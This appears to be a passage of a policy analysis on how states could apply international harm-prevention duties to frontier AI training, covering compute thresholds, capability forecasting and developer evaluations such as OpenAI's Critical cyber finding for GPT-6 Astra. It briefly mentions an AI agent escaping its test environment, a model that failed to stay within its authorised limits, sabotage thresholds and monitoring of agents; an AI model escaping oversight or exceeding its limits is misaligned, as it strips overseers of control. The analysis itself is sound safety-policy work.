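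OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk for biological and chemical weapons, but as a precaution it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High". If the compute estimates are right, GPT-4.5 was the larger run, so a state that ranked the two by size would have put them in the opposite order to OpenAI's ratings. Both runs would have crossed the EU's threshold and stayed below 10^26, though GPT-4.5 would have crossed that too if its estimate is too low by a factor of two.

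Test-time compute is harder to bring within a threshold. A model can do better on a difficult task if it generates a long chain of reasoning first, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari points out that the EU Act, the revoked American order and the British code of practice all attach duties to training compute and none to the use of the model. In his hypothetical example, a model that answers at once needs 10^26 operations of training to gain an ability, while a model that uses more test-time compute might need only 10^24.

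At the planning stage, a state cannot know how long users will let a model think, but it can ask how much computing the developer plans to use for its own tests and internal work, which is where harm before release has occurred. Barnett adds that if a dangerous ability requires a very large amount of test-time compute, only companies with big clusters could use it, and a government that monitors clusters would already be watching them.

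### Distillation, reuse and scattered training

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging an existing model. Ansari lists these three techniques and heavy test-time compute, all of which Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified.

Distillation can leave much of the compute behind a model's abilities out of the official count. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model may perform nearly as well on the tasks it learned. Under the EU's guidelines, the company counts the 5 × 10^24 and the compute used to generate the answers, if these are not public, but not the training of the parent. Unless it generates a very large number of answers, it reports a figure below 10^25. One reason for the European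 Commission's rule is that a developer that trains on another company's outputs may not know the parent's compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, and also covered distilled models that cost more than 5 million dollars to produce.

Further training by another company is a similar problem. As a rough criterion, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could take a published model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and use another 5 × 10^24, a sixth of the original compute, to train it to break into computers. The result might be close to Run A, the invented model in the earlier examples that was likely to damage foreign hospitals.

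Spreading a training run across several sites affects how easily it can be detected more than how its computing power is counted. Chips normally have to exchange updates continuously over very fast connections, which keeps a large run inside one site. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then combines its changes with those from the other sites over ordinary long-distance links. Barnett cites recent work of this kind from leading companies and smaller groups, and warns that developers could use it to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

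The total the law counts is the same wherever the chips are, but a government that looks only at its own territory may miss it. If a company divides a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations equally among four countries, each government sees less than 4 × 10^25, so none sees a run above 10^26. The Prevention Articles require each State of origin to comply, so its law would have to count the whole run, including the part abroad.

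### Small models with dangerous subjects

Models trained on biological data are the clearest case in which the training data matters more than the amount of compute. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none that developers had publicly disclosed. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. As a precaution, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. That decision probably affected the risk far more than any change in compute would have, and no compute threshold would have reflected it.

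The revoked American order tried to solve this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of about 20. It would be sensible for states to copy this approach, but it helps only with dangers officials have already thought of, which was the International Law Commission's objection to lists.

Lowering the general compute threshold would cover too many runs. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that of ordinary work such as speech transcription, spam filtering and predicting protein structures. It finds that the compute for one academic experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, and concludes that controls strict enough to stop such campaigns would also disrupt a great deal of legitimate research and business. Its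 examples mostly concern running models rather than training them, and much of the harm it considers, such as floods of false content, might not count as significant transboundary harm. But training thresholds have the same problem, because one low enough to include every dangerous small model would also include thousands of harmless ones.

Models that raise different concerns also cross the compute threshold. Epoch AI's list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, alongside language models that can write software. A training run's compute therefore doesn't show whether it will produce a model that makes convincing films or one that can attack a power company.

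A single model's risk can change while its compute stays the same, as it did when OpenAI repeated its security tests with the instructions and software of ChatGPT.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that legislators who rely on a fixed number overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She noted that some smaller models outperform larger ones and that some techniques improve a model after training. If governments keep thresholds, she recommended that they adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

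Bommasani and colleagues largely accept these criticisms. They conclude that governments should not use compute thresholds alone, because different kinds of models need very different amounts of compute, efficiency improves quickly, and compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. They add that distillation and large amounts of synthetic data make compute difficult to count. They think compute, if governments use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter. Many commenters on a draft disagreed about whether to keep the thresholds, but all of them acknowledged serious flaws.

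Hooker and her opponents disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Heim and Koessler also reject compute as the only test, and Ansari, writing two years later with more evidence against the thresholds, still considers them useful for a first screening. The remaining disagreement is about what governments do in practice with models below the threshold. Hooker's worry is justified if officials treat low compute as a sign of safety, because they would then let through distilled models, specialised biological models and most further training. The defence of thresholds is sound if officials investigate runs that use a lot of compute and draw no conclusion about the rest.

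Critics also have to say what officials should look at before training. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the problems of any single threshold but prefers a definition based on a 12-month window, which keeps the focus on what systems can do. But nobody can measure an untrained model's capabilities, so officials would have to apply that definition to predicted capabilities. A provider that uses the EU's rebuttal procedure to contest the presumption before training likewise has little to offer except forecasts.

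### Should the line rise or fall?

European governments have mostly discussed raising the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found that by April it had not committed to an update.

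The EU uses its compute threshold to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time, so raising the threshold makes sense for that purpose. If frontier compute doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon includes models far behind the most advanced.

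Under Article 2 of the Prevention Articles, a model's risk depends on how much harm it could do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a more capable model. As efficiency improves, developers can reach that level of ability with less compute, so a compute threshold meant to mark it would have to fall. Barnett reaches the same conclusion for treaties that prohibit large runs. Better defences, such as faster vaccines or automatic repair of software flaws, could offset some of this fall by making a given ability less harmful, but there is no sign that they would keep pace with the efficiency gains.

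A state applying the Prevention Articles should therefore be wary of copying the 10^26 threshold from American law. Failing to report a dangerous run is also a more serious error than reporting a harmless one. A developer that notifies a harmless run has to send a number and explain how it calculated it, while an unreported dangerous run leaves the state without the information it needs to assess the risk and warn its neighbours. This favours a low threshold for notification, perhaps the EU's 10^25 or less, with a much lower one for biological data. The duty to notify should stay separate from full assessments and waits of up to six months, because attaching these to every notice would increase the burden.

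The state would also have to revise the threshold often. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when adopted will be 36 times too high after two years. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and the legislature would then have to act on the recommendation.

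## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast before a model is trained?

A compute figure gives the size of a training run, but to apply Article 2 of the Prevention Articles, a state needs to know what the finished model could do to people in other countries, such as whether it could break into a foreign hospital's network without human help. A capability forecast is an attempt to predict this while the developer is still planning the run. Developers already make narrower forecasts because they want some assurance that an expensive run will produce a better model.

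### What scaling laws predict

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its training loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 1.8 means about 17 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. Later researchers added a constant to improve the fit, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the result in a simple form, here written for compute:

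L(C) = ε + (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss and C is the compute. ε is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. C₀ and α describe how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. A developer estimates ε, C₀ and α from small runs, then calculates the loss at the planned size. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above ε, and removing half would take about 1,000 times the compute.

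A fuller version by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, explained in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), splits the loss above the floor into two parts. One shrinks as the model gains parameters and the other as it trains on more tokens, so a developer can use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

These formulas describe what researchers have observed, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law. The slope can also differ between ranges of sizes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local approximation. A developer that changes its data or network design has to refit the curve.

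Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, a state could not tell whether the model would have dangerous capabilities, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from code that exploits software flaws. If a model went from very poor to expert on those tokens, and its loss on them fell from 3 to 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and dangerous capabilities, since it rewards success at tasks and does not aim to reduce this loss.

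The same limit applies to a proposal that OpenAI made in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, the company published how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and suggested that the industry use this measure to track the pace of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Officials could use regular figures to see how quickly a developer's pre-training was improving, but not to predict whether its next model could attack a power company.

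### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while much larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. If that were generally true, a state could not rely on any forecast made before training.

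Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens and counts as correct only if all are right. A model that gets each token right half the time answers correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. With 80 per cent accuracy per token it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and with 95 per cent accuracy it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Later work mostly supported Schaeffer's view. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) lists four papers or reports, Schaeffer's among them, as evidence that small models can predict the abilities of large ones.

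Schaeffer's argument is useful for forecasting but gives states less reassurance. An intrusion into a hospital's network is also all-or-nothing, because an agent that completes nine of the ten necessary steps does not get in. The harm can therefore appear suddenly even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. But a developer that measures the success rate of each step can estimate when agents will start to complete the whole intrusion.

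Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who trained groups of same-size models from different random starting values. On many tasks, some models in a group solved the task reliably while others failed completely, and the proportion that succeeded rose with model size. The 2026 paper confirmed the pattern with ten versions each of several small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. It traced sudden gains on a task to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to.

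Models of the same size can differ in whether they acquire an ability, which weakens the evidence from a single small model. If two in ten models of a given size would acquire an ability, a developer that trained only one would have an 80 per cent chance of missing it. The developer could train several small models, but it can afford only one full-sized run, so it can forecast only the probability that this run will produce the ability.

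### Smaller models, early checkpoints and earlier generations

Researchers have since developed several ways to predict an ability itself, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two. The first uses small models to predict loss from compute, then predicts the score on a task from the loss. The second gives small models extra training on the task and measures how much this lowers the model size at which the ability appears. Its developers reported that they could anticipate emergent abilities up to four times earlier than with older methods. The survey also compares two versions of an open model, OpenLLaMA, and notes that abilities appeared earlier in the one with better training data, a difference that a forecast from compute alone would have missed.

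Signs inside a model can give warning of a new capability during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values, to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern by finding what followed the same token earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks at the previous token, always has to form first. The order in which the models formed this component almost exactly matched the order in which they learned induction, and its formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

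Howe tested his method on an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons. The component formed in all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction, so every warning was false. A stricter rule that also looked for the other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and nobody has described the mechanism for planning an intrusion. Howe also works alone and with small models. A state must make its finding before training starts, so a warning during training comes too late.

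Earlier generations of models are the most practical source of evidence at the planning stage. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They fitted each method to older models, used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones on six benchmarks, and measured the error. Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers (Elo) or a single number summarising many benchmark results (PC-1).

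| Method | Error when starting from training compute | Error when starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the best method was typically wrong by about 8 percentage points and the worst by about 20. The best forecasts from release date were more accurate than the best from compute, probably because the date also reflects improvements in AI methods. But the date is inconvenient for a state to use, because it is the same for every model released at the same time. A forecast from the date estimates what a leading developer will be able to do by then, but does not show whether a particular run will be among the leading ones.

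All six benchmarks in this comparison measure knowledge, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions. Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast how well agents would do on practical tasks in January 2026. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, they predicted scores of 55 per cent with a simple set-up and 66 per cent with the best available one. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, they predicted 54 and 87 per cent respectively. They warned that these figures might be too low because the method did not account for models that use more compute while working.

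The difference in a model's results between a simple and an elaborate set-up can be larger than the error of the forecast. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired about 33 per cent of the programs with the researchers' simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public ones. A state would have to ask which set-up a developer's forecast is for. If others may misuse the model, the higher figure is the relevant one.

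### Extrapolating a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

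If the trend continues, a horizon of H₀ grows to H₀ × 2^(t/d) after a time t, where d is the doubling time. The result depends heavily on d. When METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a doubling time of about 4 months for models released since late 2024, based on METR's data on the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours.

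| Doubling time | Horizon after one year, from five hours | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 16 hours | about 54 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 89 days | about 86 hours | about 1,470 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of five one year ahead and by a factor of 27 two years ahead. The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729. Starting from the lower end with the slowest doubling time gives about 9 hours after a year, and starting from the upper end with the fastest gives about 210 hours.

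Small decisions by the testers affect these figures. METR (2026) reported in March that the choice of tasks alone often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent estimates by up to 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Human experts had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the rest would take them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

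A 50 per cent success rate is also an odd standard for danger, because an attacker, or an agent that has escaped its test environment, can try many targets and needs only one success. In METR's model, the horizon for a success probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at five hours and β at 1, an AI system would succeed 10 per cent of the time on 45-hour tasks, and ten independent attempts at such a task would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest.

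Software tasks are also a poor guide to other abilities. METR (2026) found that horizons for tasks that involve reading and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A state worried about cyberattacks therefore needs a trend for AI's ability to carry them out, such as the one Britain has.

### The British cyber trend

AISI gives models tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and estimates how long each task would take an expert. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

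A doubling time of 8 months means just under threefold growth in a year, and 4.7 months means almost sixfold. An official who used the November figure for a run lasting into the following autumn would have had to double the forecast within three months, and the new forecast would soon have been too low as well. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction.

The estimates did not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them kept the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The task set was weaker, because only six tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and the newest models succeeded at nearly all of those. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates their abilities.

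A forecast may also need revising for a model that already exists. After AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated company networks).

### How forecasters have done

AISI also made a more specific prediction about Zero Energy, its hardest range, which took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

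The test itself may explain part of the surprise. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a network setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no human defenders were present. Even so, the institute had specialised staff and early access to leading models, and it was wrong about a test it had designed. It sees no sign of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

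On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. She had extended the long-run trend and raised the result a little because progress might have accelerated, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and raised her estimate to over 100 hours.

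The February measurement is weaker evidence than her revision suggests. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is compatible with all three doubling times in the table above. METR's tests also cannot confirm a horizon of 100 hours, so it may never be possible to check her revised forecast.

Progress at Anthropic was also faster than forecasters expected. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

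METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. A forecast based only on compute would therefore have been too low. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Mowshowitz says the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes unreleased models. A government that follows only public releases would see the change late.

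Other forecasts have been too high. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with how OpenAI's staff use AI agents. He finds that the length of real research task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. That length also lagged behind *AI 2027*, an influential scenario from the AI Futures Project that describes a rapid approach to superhuman AI. Mowshowitz, however, puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario's timeline.

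OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports Naam on how capable agents are. In October, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of tasks that take a person about 12 hours. But the agents' success rate had doubled from 23 per cent in March. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models.

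The gap between tests and real work probably matters less for hacking than for research. METR's tasks are well specified, and a program can check the results. A researcher often has to judge whether an answer is any good, but an intruder knows at once whether it has got in. The gap may be larger for biological weapons, since someone has to do the physical work in a laboratory.

### How certain must a forecast be?

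Because Article 2 concerns the probability of harm, a forecast does not have to predict exactly what the model will do. Suppose officials judge that a model could disable a foreign hospital's network if it could complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time. A developer's latest model can complete 10-hour tasks half the time, and its next will be ready in eight months. The next model would reach 22 hours if that task length doubles every 7 months, 40 hours if it doubles every 4 months, and about 67 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

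An official who reported only the first figure would conclude that the run was safe. Suppose the official gives the slow trend a probability of 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. The model then has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the dangerous level. The chance of harm is lower, because the model would also have to escape or someone would have to misuse it. If the probability of that were 1 in 20, the run would carry a 1 per cent risk of an attack on a hospital abroad. Under the Commission's spectrum, that risk could be enough if many patients might die, but probably not if the attack would lead only to a few days of repairs.

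A properly informed observer would also know how wrong earlier forecasts had been. After the events of 2026, a state could not reasonably rely on a single estimate just below the dangerous level. But if officials obtained the developer's internal results, used a range of growth rates, and still found no appreciable chance of the ability that later caused the harm, the harm may have been unforeseeable, which would protect the state under this standard.

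Forecasters can dismiss many runs on evidence, so not every run would qualify, even if they can never rule anything out with certainty. For example, Run C, the invented translator of appliance manuals, would have no training in operating software and no tools. A run that uses the same methods and data as an existing model, with no more compute, is unlikely to produce abilities that the existing model lacks. It is easier to show that a model will probably stay below a level that others have already reached safely than to predict what the most advanced model will do.

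### Leaving a margin for error

Forecasts err by large factors, so a state could require a full assessment well before the forecast reaches the dangerous level. This safety margin should depend on how much a model could improve between the last test and the end of the run, and on how wrong the last test could be. In the 40-hour example, the model's horizon would grow by a factor of 6.7 over eight months at the fastest rate. Doubling that to allow for measurement error, based on METR's uncertainty, gives a margin of about 13. The state would then assess any planned run whose developer already had a model with a horizon of about three hours.

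The margin should arguably be larger on the dangerous side, because most of the known errors in testing understate what models can do. AISI's token limit lowers scores, better tools would raise them, and the institute described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". METR's 50 per cent horizons are an exception, since most of the corrections it considered would reduce them.

A margin can end up covering everything. At three hours, it would include almost every company that trains frontier models. The line also depends on which growth rate the state takes as the fastest. With a doubling time of 4 months, it would be five hours. A margin also treats ability as a single number, although agents at one company succeeded at some kinds of work three times as often as at others. These are good reasons not to prohibit a run just because it falls within the margin. They are weaker reasons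 not to assess it, since an assessment takes some staff time and requires the developer to disclose results it already has.

The margin also depends on how long the state has to look ahead. If the developer tested its unfinished model every month, the possible growth between tests would fall from a factor of 6.7 to about 1.3. With the same allowance for measurement error, the margin would shrink from 13 to about 2.5, and the warning level would rise from three hours to about 16, but only if the tests can be trusted.

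## Can evaluations settle the question before harm appears?

Capability forecasts start from test results on existing models, so they can be no more reliable than those tests. The tests that matter most for the Prevention Articles measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a weapon.

### From a score to a finding

Nobody can test the harm itself, so a developer has to infer the danger from what it can test. The developer describes a way the harm might happen, such as an amateur making a known pathogen, and decides what ability a model would need to make this much more likely. That ability is the capability threshold. The developer then chooses tasks that need similar skills, and people judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

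OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this procedure. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having decided in advance what scores would suggest danger. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and considers how sound the tests were. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study, before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject.

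Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, leaves more to judgement. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety once a threshold applies. The table compares the two companies' thresholds, using the February text for Anthropic.

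| Danger | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or helps expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | No separate threshold |
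| AI research | Equals a capable mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Doubles the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress |
| Sabotage by the model | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely |

According to Anthropic (2026), an April revision later clarified that its threshold for AI research refers to the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and a May revision changed its threshold for novel weapons.

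Neither company wrote its thresholds for the Prevention Articles. OpenAI's framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is thousands of times the 20 million dollars in Run A, the invented model that breaks into foreign hospitals. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that people could not have produced with the tools of 2021, a condition absent from Article 2. A model at High or Critical almost certainly needs an assessment, but a model below High may need one too.

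A state also needs to know how the company reached its conclusion. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests and had not yet specified OpenAI's response to Critical capabilities. Under the Prevention Articles, a public authority has to evaluate the developer's assessment. The label "High" gives it very little to evaluate, so it would need the tasks, the scores and the reasons for the judgement.

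### Before, during and after the run

At the planning stage, testers can examine only existing models, but they can learn a good deal about the next one from the results. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest to find hidden text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. Based on the results of older models, OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. That assumption proved right in February 2026, when it released the first model that it treated as High.

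Anthropic tried to make this inference more exact. An earlier version of its policy called for a safety buffer, so that a clean result would still hold after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates, and considered the danger minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The assumption of smooth improvement now looks less safe, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists possible sudden changes in relevant abilities with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

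Once a run has produced a usable checkpoint, testers can examine the model itself. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete both of AISI's networks, which is better evidence of improvement. For a decision about danger, the exact rates matter less than the fact that both versions could take over the simulated network unaided.

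A developer can stop or change a run after such a test. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller runs and tested how the models behaved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from isolated research to use by staff, and again before release.

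These rules are voluntary and OpenAI can change them, but they weaken the argument that nobody can interrupt a frontier run for safety reasons. OpenAI accepted its new controls even though it described their cost and delay as great. That delay was a matter of weeks, however, while the Prevention Articles allow notified states up to six months to reply.

Tests on the finished model come too late to inform the decision to train it. They can still prevent its release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave it as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But other countries had already borne whatever risk the training carried. For a state, the result is mainly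 useful for judging the next run.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

The clearest public record of a capability finding concerns GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all Astra agents, including those in training and evaluation.

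OpenAI did not make the full designation until 1 September, and it explained the decision in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. During the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

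Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and began the rollout two days later, on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

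The published evidence is deep but narrower than the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" well-defended critical systems. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, though the company may have had further evidence that it did not publish. The finding is more believable than a finding of safety would have been because it went against OpenAI's interest in a quick release, although a reputation for powerful models also attracts customers.

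OpenAI needed only a few days of tests to see that it could not rule out the danger, and another 25 days to confirm it. If a state's duties began only with a confirmed finding, the developer could continue under the old rules for most of a month with a model that turned out to be dangerous. A finding that the danger cannot be ruled out would be a better trigger for an assessment, because it is close to the "plausible indications" that oblige a state to investigate under the Institute of International Law's resolution.

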